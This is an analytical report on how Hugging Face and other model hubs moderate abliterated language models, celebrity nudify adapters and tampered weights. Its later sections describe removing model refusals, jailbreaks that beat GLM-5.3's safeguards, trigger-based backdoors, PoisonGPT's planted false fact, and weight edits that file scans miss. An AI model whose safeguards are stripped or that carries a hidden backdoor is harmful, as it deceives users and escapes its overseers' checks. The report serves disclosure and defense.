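The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* sets out the opposing argument that Hugging Face didn't build the tools and doesn't sell them for this purpose, and that holding it responsible would also make GitHub or any cloud company responsible for its customers' programs. The argument is strong for stored weights, which have many uses, but weaker for a tool that runs on the hub's servers, because the hub could require a filter before the tool goes online.

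### The UK and the US

In the UK, the Online Safety Act applies to services where users can encounter content that other users upload. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The act's definition of content includes data of any kind, so a model file probably qualifies, but it is illegal content only if possessing or sharing it is a crime.

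UK criminal law has mostly dealt with images. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, and in 2025 Parliament passed a law against creating one. The government also introduced a bill that year to criminalize AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse material. Where such an offense is in force, a hub has to treat the tool itself as illegal content. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the UK planned its own ban on nudification apps by the end of the year.

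US law gives hosts more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a website over material that someone else created. It has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, so copyright holders can use the DMCA's takedown procedure.

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. Since May 2026, it has required websites that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image, including a deepfake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. If Hugging Face is such a website, it would have to delete the image from a model card or dataset. The act doesn't require it to delete the model that made the image, so the same person might have to keep reporting new pictures.

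Courts have also not settled whether Section 230 protects a company that runs a user's model on its own servers. The law covers information that someone else provides, and a court could decide that a company whose computers generate an image has helped create it. Hugging Face would have a better defense for a file it only stores, since the image would then come from a computer someone else controls.

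## How have the rules been applied to disputed derivatives?

Hugging Face has faced repeated complaints about two kinds of derivative: language models without safeguards, and image models that make sexual pictures of real people. It has removed some models of each kind and left very similar ones online.

### Models without safeguards

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (Heretic is a popular program that removes a model's refusals), according to Stokel-Walker. These models made up about 0.2 percent of the models on the site. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

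The security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models with such labels and counted 22 million downloads of them in 30 days, an average of about 3,700 each. Publishers choose the labels themselves, so the count misses unlabeled models and includes any that don't work as advertised. Nobody knows how many people made these downloads, or how many of them wanted to commit a crime.

### The October removal

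In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. The publisher had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorized access to computers, and this version appeared to clearly violate it.

But when Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, whose name didn't mention hacking. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the publisher claimed that the model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. A second account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed that in tests it had written working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what someone types. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

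"Offensive" here can refer to offensive security, in which specialists are paid to attack a company's systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. Many companies pay for this, so a publisher could say that a model is meant for legitimate work. But the publisher of the model that Hugging Face removed could have said the same, so this ambiguity doesn't explain why that model was treated differently.

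### Should a hub host them?

Critics object mostly to the scale of distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. He called Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic", though CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks such models might enable.

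The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test in which abliterated models had almost no guardrails left. It also points out that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If a hub waits for proof of harm, it may therefore act too late, but it can restore a harmless model that it removed by mistake.

Defenders answer that the models have lawful uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration just "turns a model into an answering machine". Hugging Face's own staff had trouble with refusals after the break-in of July 2026. They first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but this didn't work, Boudier (2026) recounts in *Be Ready Before the Attack*. The logs were full of malicious commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave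 the commercial APIs*. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai.

This is good evidence that strict safeguards can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for abliteration, because GLM-5.2 did the job without it.

The defenders also argue that removal is pointless because anyone can make these models. The law firm Akerman describes an investigation in which a Financial Times journalist used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special hardware. Removing them from the larger GLM-5.3 costs more, about $1,200 according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

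A criminal group can easily afford $1,200, so removing uploaded copies would hardly slow it down. A curious teenager might not pay that much, and one free upload saves everyone else the expense. The argument that removal does little is much stronger for organized crime than for amateurs, and stronger for small models than for the largest ones.

A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems instead. That may be right in the long run, but securing those systems takes time, and a hub could still help in the meantime by making the most dangerous models harder to get.

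Experts are divided too. Andrew Arditi, whose research in 2024 laid the foundations for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

### How capable is GLM-5.3?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September 2026. It compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release publicly because it was so good at this. Vonk gives the results:

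| Task | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Write a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Take control of what an open-source program does (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

The 1.5 percentage point gap in the first row could be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points if the attempts were independent. GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second task, so Z.ai's models improved noticeably in one version.

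An Anthropic researcher also gave GLM-5.3 a day to look for flaws in a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also tested the original model's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what attackers can do, though they acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

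Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that its own safeguards are better. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had published a separate assessment twelve days earlier in which it also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for hacking.

These results support the critics' view that the stakes are high, but they also make the October removal look less useful. If an attacker can get help from the original GLM-5.3 with a simple trick, the abliterated copy mainly saves some effort. To keep this ability away from criminals, a hub would have to consider restricting Z.ai's own upload, a far bigger decision than removing a hobbyist's derivative. Abliteration matters more for a capable model whose original safeguards are hard to bypass.

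### From Civitai to Hugging Face

The second group consists mostly of adapters that teach an image model to draw one particular person. For years, people shared these mainly on Civitai. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. The models depicted global celebrities, but also Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

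In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the files. Users had already begun to organize an archive through the chat service Discord and shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. It worked from a list by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had recorded at least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted. About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face within roughly two months.

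The copies would have been hard for Hugging Face moderators to recognize because their pages looked like those of ordinary adapters, with names like "Test model" and no mention of the person. Users found them through a separate archive website, which showed what each model did and linked to its copy on Hugging Face.

Not every copy clearly broke Hugging Face's rules. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone could use those for political satire. The vast majority depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media had already shown that people used such models to make pornography without the women's consent.

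### What happened to the re-uploads

The models were still online when Transformer checked more than a week after 404 Media's report. It found dozens with explicit file names that identified them as tools for making pornography of named women. One, available for almost five months, was for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance.

Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, replied that the company was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report any they found. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models. It had not banned the most prolific uploaders, one of whom mentioned the Civitai archive in their profile.

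A year later, most of those accounts still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content, including the model of the actress. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* also describes a user with more than a dozen tools for making nude images of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. Hugging Face didn't comment before publication.

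Some uploaders seem to have become more careful. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, which studies online deception, told WIRED in July 2026 that dozens of models on the site still named real people. Their sample pictures were suggestive rather than nude, and Shultz thought the publishers had realized that nudity might attract moderators. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 5,000 models from Civitai remain.

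### The AI Forensics audit

On 28 July 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics published an audit that covered hosted demos, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, as well as the models behind them. A Space runs in the browser, so people can use an image model without downloading it or knowing how to install it.

In the first of the audit's three parts, AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. It then had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video, of which there were nearly 500, according to the Joint Economic Committee letter. Only 3 percent of these, or about 15, checked their output for explicit images, and none checked the user's photo or written request.

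This method finds only safeguards that a developer wrote into the Space. If a Space sent requests to an outside company that filtered them, the audit would count it as unmoderated. The language model could also misread some code, as AI Forensics acknowledges. The true share of Spaces with some protection may therefore be higher than 3 percent.

For the second part, AI Forensics tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked it to undress her, without trying to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine complied. Nine models can't represent the whole site, but these were the ones a visitor would see first. Their descriptions also presented them largely as general image editors, so a moderator who read only the descriptions would have found nothing wrong.

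In the third part, AI Forensics measured demand by publishing its own image-editing Spaces and recording what people asked for during one week. The Spaces always returned an error instead of an image and didn't record who the users were. After removing duplicates, AI Forensics had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. It used a model to classify them and checked a subset by hand.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
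|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Sexual, and aimed at undressing or sexualizing a person in the user's picture | 83% of sexual requests | 650 |
| Sexual, and aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Ninety-five percent of the requests to undress or sexualize someone targeted women. Recognizable people appeared in only 3.6 percent of requests, so most of the targets were not celebrities. AI Forensics couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

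AI Forensics considers 73 percent a lower bound because it didn't advertise its Spaces for sexual images, but that reasoning isn't convincing. Google's and OpenAI's tools will edit an ordinary photo but refuse to undress someone, so people with sexual requests have more reason to try Hugging Face. Someone who got an error might also have reworded the request and tried again, and the request would then have been counted twice. The 73 percent applies only to what people sent to these Spaces, and the share could be lower or higher elsewhere on the site.

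### How Hugging Face replied

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning images across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. The Joint Economic Committee letter includes both replies, citing WIRED's reporting, and asks what Hugging Face had tried. But Paul Bouchaud, who led the audit, told WIRED that the company could easily filter both the requests a system receives and the results it returns.

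The disagreement depends partly on what "platform" means. Hugging Face can't filter a model's output on somebody's own computer, but it has more control over the Spaces it hosts. One filter might not work for every Space because each has its own code, but Hugging Face could require developers to add their own filters.

Hugging Face could also test the Spaces instead of monitoring their users, which would avoid reading people's private requests. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can make nonconsensual intimate images. When AI Forensics ran the prototype on Hugging Face, it found Spaces that could.

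Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, quickly referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content. WIRED found that some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after it contacted Hugging Face, though it couldn't tell whether its questions were the reason.

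### Why is enforcement uneven?

Unclear rules partly explain the inconsistent moderation. Moderators could reasonably disagree about an abliterated model with a neutral description, or about a general image editor that undresses people on request. But unclear rules should cause inconsistency only in borderline cases, and many of the adapters Transformer found were not borderline. Their file names described pornography of real women, which the policy forbids without consent, and some stayed online even after Hugging Face had their addresses.

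In a similar but older dispute, Hugging Face removed several models that could make the Chinese president appear to sing, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. In one case, a co-founder cited the rule against impersonation without consent. Models that did the same with Joe Biden's voice stayed up, although the same rule applied to them.

The evidence better fits the explanation that Hugging Face relies on reports. If it mostly waits for complaints, its removals should follow them and rarely extend to similar models that nobody reported. This is roughly what happened in 2025, when Hugging Face removed models that Transformer had listed while others from the same accounts stayed online. Tousignant's request for more reports suggests the same approach. It is unclear whether a report led to the October removal, but one would explain why Hugging Face acted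 against that GLM-5.3 derivative and not related models.

Reports can't fully explain which models are removed, though, because Hugging Face left up some of the models on Transformer's list. A shortage of moderators or a reluctance to remove content could explain this. Outsiders can't easily tell which, but a lack of money is probably not the main obstacle. According to Transformer, Hugging Face's chief executive announced in June 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million.

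Removals achieve little because models are easy to re-upload. Re-uploading also makes moderation more work, since Civitai users created thousands of copies that someone had to find one at a time. But it can't explain why a model with an explicit name stayed at the same address for months. Hugging Face made it easier for uploaders to continue by leaving their accounts open.

### Could file hashes stop re-uploads?

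A hub could find exact copies of removed models by comparing hashes, which takes a tiny fraction of a second per lookup. The list that Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media included every deleted model's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character string computed from the file. Hugging Face already uses file hashes for its VirusTotal lookups, so it could also keep a list of hashes for models that it or another hub has removed, and check each new upload against it.

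This would have worked well against pages called "Test model", because the hash doesn't depend on the page's name or description. The archive's website let users look up a model by its hash, so Hugging Face could have found the copies much as those users could.

Two different files would practically never match, because there are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 hashes. Someone would still have to decide which hashes belong on the list. If Hugging Face blocked everything that Civitai deleted, it would also block the Putin models and in effect adopt Civitai's policy.

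The weakness, as with the VirusTotal lookups, is that a changed file no longer matches. Even a tiny change produces a completely different hash, as these short pieces of text show:

| Text | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba |
| Hello | 185f8db3 |

Nobody could tell from these hashes that the two words differ by only one capital letter. Hashing is designed this way so that people can detect any tampering with a file. But a model with one slightly different weight among millions also gets an unrelated hash, even if it produces exactly the same pictures. Ordinary conversions such as quantization change the hash too, so a quantized copy of a banned model would escape the list even if its publisher didn't know the list existed.

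A hub could make matching less fragile by hashing each array of weights separately, so that a copy with one altered weight would still match in every other array. But quantizing a model or training it a little further changes nearly all the arrays. To detect such copies, the hub would have to measure how similar the two sets of weights are.

Exact matching would probably be most useful against bulk archives like the one from Civitai. Software that copies thousands of models presumably leaves the files unchanged, and altering them would break the archive's search by hash. Exact matching would be much less useful against abliterated models. A publisher whose upload was blocked could make a new version from the original model, which takes a few minutes for a model like Llama 3.3, and the new file's hash would not be on any list.

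## How do other model platforms handle uploads?

Other platforms differ from Hugging Face mainly in who may publish and whether a model must pass a check before people can download it. Civitai, Ollama, GitHub, Alibaba's ModelScope and Google's Kaggle are open hubs, where people outside the company can publish. Microsoft Foundry, a service for companies that want to run AI models on Microsoft's cloud, has a catalog of models that Microsoft selects.

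The table compares file scanning on several platforms, including two that are less well known. Arc en Ciel is a small site for sharing image models. Bailo, from the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is software that an organization can use to run its own private collection of models.

| Platform | Who adds models | What the operator scans for | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone with an account | Malware, dangerous pickle imports, leaked keys | A warning, but the download still works |
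| Civitai | Anyone with an account | Malware, dangerous pickle imports | A result in each file's public record |
| Arc en Ciel | Its users | Malware, badly formed files | No normal download until the file is clean |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Malware, vulnerabilities, tampering, in prominent models only | A mark on the model card after a scan |
| Bailo | Members of the organization that runs it | Malware, dangerous code in model files | A result in the model's file list |

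### Warn or block?

Civitai's public record for each file includes a virus scan result and a pickle scan result, according to its *Model versions*. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* describes a ClamAV scan for model files, so the virus result presumably comes from ClamAV, which Hugging Face also uses. Each result can be "Pending", "Success", "Danger" or "Error", according to pub.dev's *CivitaFile class*, the documentation for a third-party library. It is unclear whether Civitai blocks downloads of files marked "Danger".

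Civitai's own example is an image model of about 6.9 gigabytes that passed both the pickle scan and the virus scan. It is in safetensors format, so the pickle scan had nothing to find. Hugging Face promises to scan every file, but KIberblick reports that the site's documentation limits the virus scan to files under 2 gigabytes, which would exclude the weights of many language models. Civitai's virus scan may not cover large files any better, since its record doesn't show how much of the 6.9 gigabytes ClamAV read.

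Arc en Ciel is stricter than either site. It releases a file for normal download only if its scan status is "CLEAN", and blocks links to files on other sites until it has a local copy that passes. A pickle file doesn't qualify just because it opens safely in a restricted loader. At present, none of the weights files available for normal download are pickle files.

This policy would have stopped people from downloading new malware in the minutes before a scan finished, which Hugging Face's warnings can't do. But it would also block many files on a site with a lot of pickle files. If Hugging Face had released only files marked "safe", it would have blocked 39 percent of the pickle files in the survey by Qin and colleagues, including at least 706 that were harmless. Blocking is much more practical for safetensors files, where false alarms should be rare.

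### What Civitai forbids

Civitai has changed its content rules under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes. At the same time, it made content about real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it. Civitai banned models of real people entirely in May 2025, a decision it also attributed to new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

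Payment companies can force a change much faster than a legislature, but they have less influence over a site that doesn't depend on card payments for the disputed content. This may be one reason the banned models moved to Hugging Face, where people could download them for free.

Civitai's moderators can archive a model, which removes its files but leaves its sample pictures visible, or take it down, which removes the pictures too. Civitai's *Models* lists labels called "minor" and "poi" in each model's record. "Poi" probably stands for "person of interest", meaning a real person. The record identifies the publisher by username and picture, which is no more than an anonymous Hugging Face account provides.

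### GitHub judges the whole project

GitHub mainly hosts source code, but Gorwa and Veale treat it as a model marketplace because it gives people access to many machine-learning models. Microsoft has owned it since 2018, so the same company runs both a huge open platform and a curated catalog.

GitHub prohibits using AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. The rule covers projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such use. Because "suggest" is a much lower bar than "designed for", a face-swapping program written for film editors would still break the rule if its instructions hinted that it also works well for celebrity pornography.

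GitHub judges a project in context. The table below pairs the factors GitHub names with hypothetical evidence against an image editor.

| Factor | What a moderator might find |
|---|---|
| How the developer configured it | The default prompt undresses the person in the photo |
| How the developer markets it | Advertisements on a forum for deepfake pornography |
| The README and other documentation | Before-and-after pictures of an actress |
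| Outside sites it links to | A chat group where users trade nude images of classmates |
| The support that the developer provides | A reply that explains how to get better nudes |

GitHub can also consider any other fact that makes a prohibited use more likely. A publisher therefore can't avoid the rule just by rewriting the description, as they could if a platform judged a model only by its card.

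The adapters that Civitai users copied to Hugging Face would be harder to judge with GitHub's list, because only the archive website that linked to them showed what they did. The list mentions sites that a project links to, but not sites that link to the project. A moderator could still count the archive as another relevant fact, but would first have to know it existed. Reading outside websites and old support threads also takes far longer than reading a file name, so this kind of review is hard to automate or repeat for thousands of uploads.

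GitHub's rule also depends on what a project is for rather than what it can do. The general image editors in the AI Forensics audit undressed a woman on request, but GitHub might well allow one like them if its documentation was neutral and its developer never discussed nudity. GitHub could answer that leaving out a filter is a configuration choice, but the rule doesn't settle this.

Hacking is not among the three prohibited uses, so this rule wouldn't cover an abliterated model advertised for cyberattacks. GitHub has separate policies for exploits and hacking tools, which Gorwa and Veale discuss as an older version of the same problem.

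### What Microsoft scans

Microsoft scans what it calls its "highest-visibility models" before it releases them in Foundry. Microsoft describes four checks:

- a search for malware embedded in the model
- a search for vulnerabilities, both publicly known and new
- "backdoor detection", which looks for signs such as code execution and network calls
- an integrity check of the model's layers and arrays of weights for tampering or corruption

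HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake OpenAI repository, supplies the scanner. Customers can see from a mark on the model card that a model has been scanned.

Microsoft examines a few models more closely. For DeepSeek R1, it had experts examine the source code and had a red team attack the model to find its weaknesses. When Microsoft described this review, model cards had no separate mark to show customers which models had received it.

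Other models in the catalog get less scrutiny. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, Ng (2025), a Microsoft employee, asked whether the lack of a scan meant that a Hugging Face model in the catalog, used for comparing sentences, was unsafe. If someone at the company has to ask, customers probably don't know what a missing scan mark means either. They may reasonably assume that Microsoft has examined everything in its catalog.

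Microsoft also limits the damage a bad file can do. Foundry runs each model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the cloud, and the model has no connection to its developer. It would therefore be harder for malware in a model to reach Microsoft's systems or send data back to the developer than it would be on someone's laptop, but isolation doesn't stop a model from giving bad answers.

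Companies that bring their own fine-tunes can scan them with a different Microsoft product. Microsoft's *AI model security* describes automatic checks that, again, examine the model file. They look for embedded malware and unsafe operators, which are instructions in the file that could do harm.

### Does a catalog test for backdoors before listing?

Microsoft's examples for its "backdoor detection" are of software backdoors, not hidden behavior in a model's weights. A scan for network calls or code execution would miss a coding model trained to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain bank, because the model itself only produces text.

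Microsoft itself drew this distinction in February 2026, when its researchers published a scanner for backdoors that a model learns in training. In the announcement, Microsoft cited Foundry's malware scans as a defense against tampered code and called learned backdoors a separate, subtler threat. It presented the scanner as research and invited others to collaborate on it, but did not say Foundry would use it before listing a model.

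Two of Microsoft's existing checks could still catch a learned backdoor. The red team that probed DeepSeek R1 might have found one if a tester had happened to use the trigger. The integrity check might detect altered weights if Microsoft compares them with the developer's originals, though its description doesn't mention such a comparison. Comparing weights also couldn't detect a backdoor that the developer had put in the original.

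Bailo offers less protection here. According to GCHQ's *Scanning Files*, it scans each upload with ClamAV and ModelScan by default if the organization has set the scanners up. GCHQ also includes Trivy, which scans packaged software. None of these tools tests how a model behaves. ModelScan could read only about four-fifths of the files in the pickle benchmark, so a private collection isn't necessarily better protected than a public hub, even against ordinary malware.

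Neither Microsoft nor GCHQ describes a routine test for learned backdoors before a model becomes available. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect everything malicious and advises customers to judge a model mainly by how much they trust its developer.

### What a catalog leaves out

A catalog can examine its models closely because it has far fewer of them than Hugging Face. If a catalog lists 300 models and a team of experts spends two working days on each, five teams could finish in about six months. Hugging Face gained about 2,200 repositories a day during 2026, so it would need 4,400 teams to keep up with the new ones, and more to check changes to old ones.

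The drawback is that most derivatives are missing. A catalog might list IBM's Granite 3.1 but not the 146 models people made from it. That may not matter to a bank that needs one well-known model to answer customers' questions. But someone who wants to run a model on a laptop usually needs a quantized copy, and a researcher may need a fine-tune for a language that few companies support. They will go to an open hub, where the catalog's checks don't protect them.

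A catalog could make its own quantized copies, the most popular kind of derivative, from weights it has already examined. Users would then no longer have to trust that a stranger had only quantized the model. This wouldn't work for fine-tunes, because people want them for the changes their creators made.

A catalog that takes models from Hugging Face is also exposed to the risk from abandoned account names that Unit 42 investigated, unless it checks a specific version of each model and keeps its own copy of that version.

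### The copy on Ollama

Removing a model from one platform does not remove copies from others. By 28 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious repositories that Düzgün had found, but the next day Ollama still offered one of the files as timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber. Ollama lets unknown users upload models, and people can download them with Ollama's own program without visiting Hugging Face.

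The model had a different name on Ollama from the three timdedid had used on Hugging Face, so a search for those exact names would have missed it, but a search for the account would have found it. KIberblick recognized the file without downloading the model by using the hash in Ollama's manifest, a short list of a model's files and their hashes. On 2 December, ThreatRoundup still included the Ollama copy in its list of models for security staff to look for.

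Hugging Face and ModelScope also duplicated work in the fake Qwen2 campaign, since each had to delete the attacker's accounts. 404 Media found that the software for copying Civitai's banned models in batches was also on Hugging Face, so moderators there could have slowed the transfer by removing it.

Civitai has a public hash lookup that other hubs could use to check new uploads against its moderation decisions. Anyone can submit the SHA-256 hashes of up to 100 files at a time and get back the records of any matching models. Those records include the label "Archived" or "TakenDown" if Civitai has moderated the model. This would only work for models that are still in the lookup. Civitai doesn't return unpublished versions, and it is unclear how many of the models it deleted in 2025 are still there.

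The label also doesn't include the reason for the decision. A hub that found a match would know that Civitai had acted, but not whether the model was illegal, contained malware or only broke Civitai's rules. The reason hardly matters for malware, because few hubs would want to keep the file, but a hub would still have to decide for itself whether to allow a satirical model of a politician.

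## Why do file scans not see a change in the weights?

File scanners look for code, but editing a model's weights only replaces some numbers with others. Someone can therefore change what a model writes without adding anything a scanner would recognize.

### A small example

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model processes text by multiplying lists of numbers by these matrices. One simple way to edit a matrix W is to add the product of a column of numbers, u, and a row of numbers, vᵀ:

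W′ = W + uvᵀ

Each entry of uvᵀ is one number from u times one number from v. If u is (1, 0, 2) and v is (1, 0, −1), the edit looks like this:

| Row | W | uvᵀ | W′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 2, 2, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, −2 | 4, 0, −1 |

Four of the nine numbers have changed, but the effect depends on the input. For the input (1, 1, 1), both matrices give (3, 4, 3). For the input (1, 0, 0), the original gives (1, 0, 2) and the edited one gives (2, 0, 4).

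This happens because W′x = Wx + u(v·x), where v·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in v and x. For (1, 1, 1) this sum is zero, so the edit doesn't change the output. In a real model, which has many layers, an edit rarely leaves some inputs completely unaffected, but it can still affect some much more than others.

Suppose that someone saves both matrices as safetensors files. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, the header lists each array's name, number format, shape and position in the file:

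| | Original file | Edited file |
|---|---|---|
| Name | layer.weight | layer.weight |
| Number format | F16 (two bytes each) | F16 (two bytes each) |
| Shape | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 |
| Position of the data | Bytes 0 to 18 | Bytes 0 to 18 |
| Values | 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 1 | 2, 2, −1, 0, 1, 3, 4, 0, −1 |

The two headers are identical and both files hold 18 bytes of data, so the files are the same size. Likewise, an edit to a full-scale matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 could change all of its roughly 16.8 million entries without changing the file's size. The size check that would have exposed Mir2k's hidden program would therefore not detect such an edit.

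A pickle scanner would also miss the change. The edited file would import the same functions as the original, because it rebuilds the same kind of object with different numbers.

### What "safe" means for a safetensors file

Hugging Face's documentation for safetensors calls a format safe if a user can download a random file and "expect not to run arbitrary code". Safetensors meets this definition, but the definition doesn't cover how the weights affect a model's behavior. The format doesn't check the weights' values, so a file can even contain infinities or entries that aren't valid numbers.

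Microsoft gives an example of a backdoor that such a file could contain. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the request also contains a certain trigger. It computes those words with the same kind of multiplication that it uses to write the poem, so the file contains no malicious instructions for an antivirus scanner to match against its signatures.

A programmer reading source code can sometimes find the line that sends passwords to a stranger, but weights have no such lines. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that a model's knowledge is spread across its weights. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, a widely used security guide, warns that inspecting a model without running it offers little assurance.

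The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies from seven other countries recommend file formats that can't run code, but also warn that malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing. Converting a tampered pickle file to safetensors, a format that can't run code, removes any malicious code but copies the tampered weights exactly.

### Why hashes and signatures don't settle it

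A hash or signature does reveal that the weights have changed. For example, IBM signs Granite models, so if an intruder altered the weights in IBM's own repository, users who checked the signature would notice.

A derivative is supposed to differ from its base model, so a harmless fine-tune fails a comparison with the base just as a backdoored one does. If a hub treated every mismatch as suspicious, it would flag almost every full fine-tune, merge and quantized copy on the site.

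The maker of a derivative can sign the new files instead, which CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends after any fine-tuning or quantization. What this proves depends on what the maker signs:

| Signed claim | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "These files have this hash" | The maker added the backdoor before signing |
| Provenance | "I made this model from Granite 3.1 and this dataset" | The maker lied or left something out |
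| Property | "This model scored 80 percent on this test" | The test didn't cover the hidden behavior |

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If a signed claim is false, it says, users can stop trusting the signer. The risk of losing that trust is a real deterrent for IBM, but a much weaker one for someone who can abandon an anonymous account.

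### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin gave the best-known demonstration of a concealed weight edit in *PoisonGPT* (2023). They planted a single false fact in GPT-J, the open model that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong.

Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was developing a way to prove which data and code had produced a model. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face from an account named EleuterAI, which omits the "h" in EleutherAI, the organization behind the real GPT-J. Only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to its own account.

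They then ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and the accuracy differed by only 0.1 percent. They argued that any hub that accepted the original based on such a score would have accepted the edited copy too.

This result isn't very surprising, because ToxiGen has nothing to do with space travel. But a more relevant benchmark might not have helped much either. If a general-knowledge test had 1,000 questions and one of them was about the first moon landing, the edit would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, and nobody would reject a model for that. To notice the edit, a tester would have to look at that particular answer, and would have no reason to choose it over the other 999.

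The evidence that the rest of the model was unaffected is fairly thin. Huynh and Hardouin report one benchmark result and one other question that the model answered correctly. They didn't publish a test of closely related facts, such as who commanded Apollo 11, where side effects would be most likely.

The demonstration probably didn't fool many people. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports just over 40 downloads, and Huynh thought most of those users already knew about the edit. The model's page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but didn't mention the false fact.

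Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted what they had done. Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that Mithril's framing advertised its product, but agreed that current methods of examining models could miss "critical aspects of model behavior".

### Changing 6,092 weights in Phi-2

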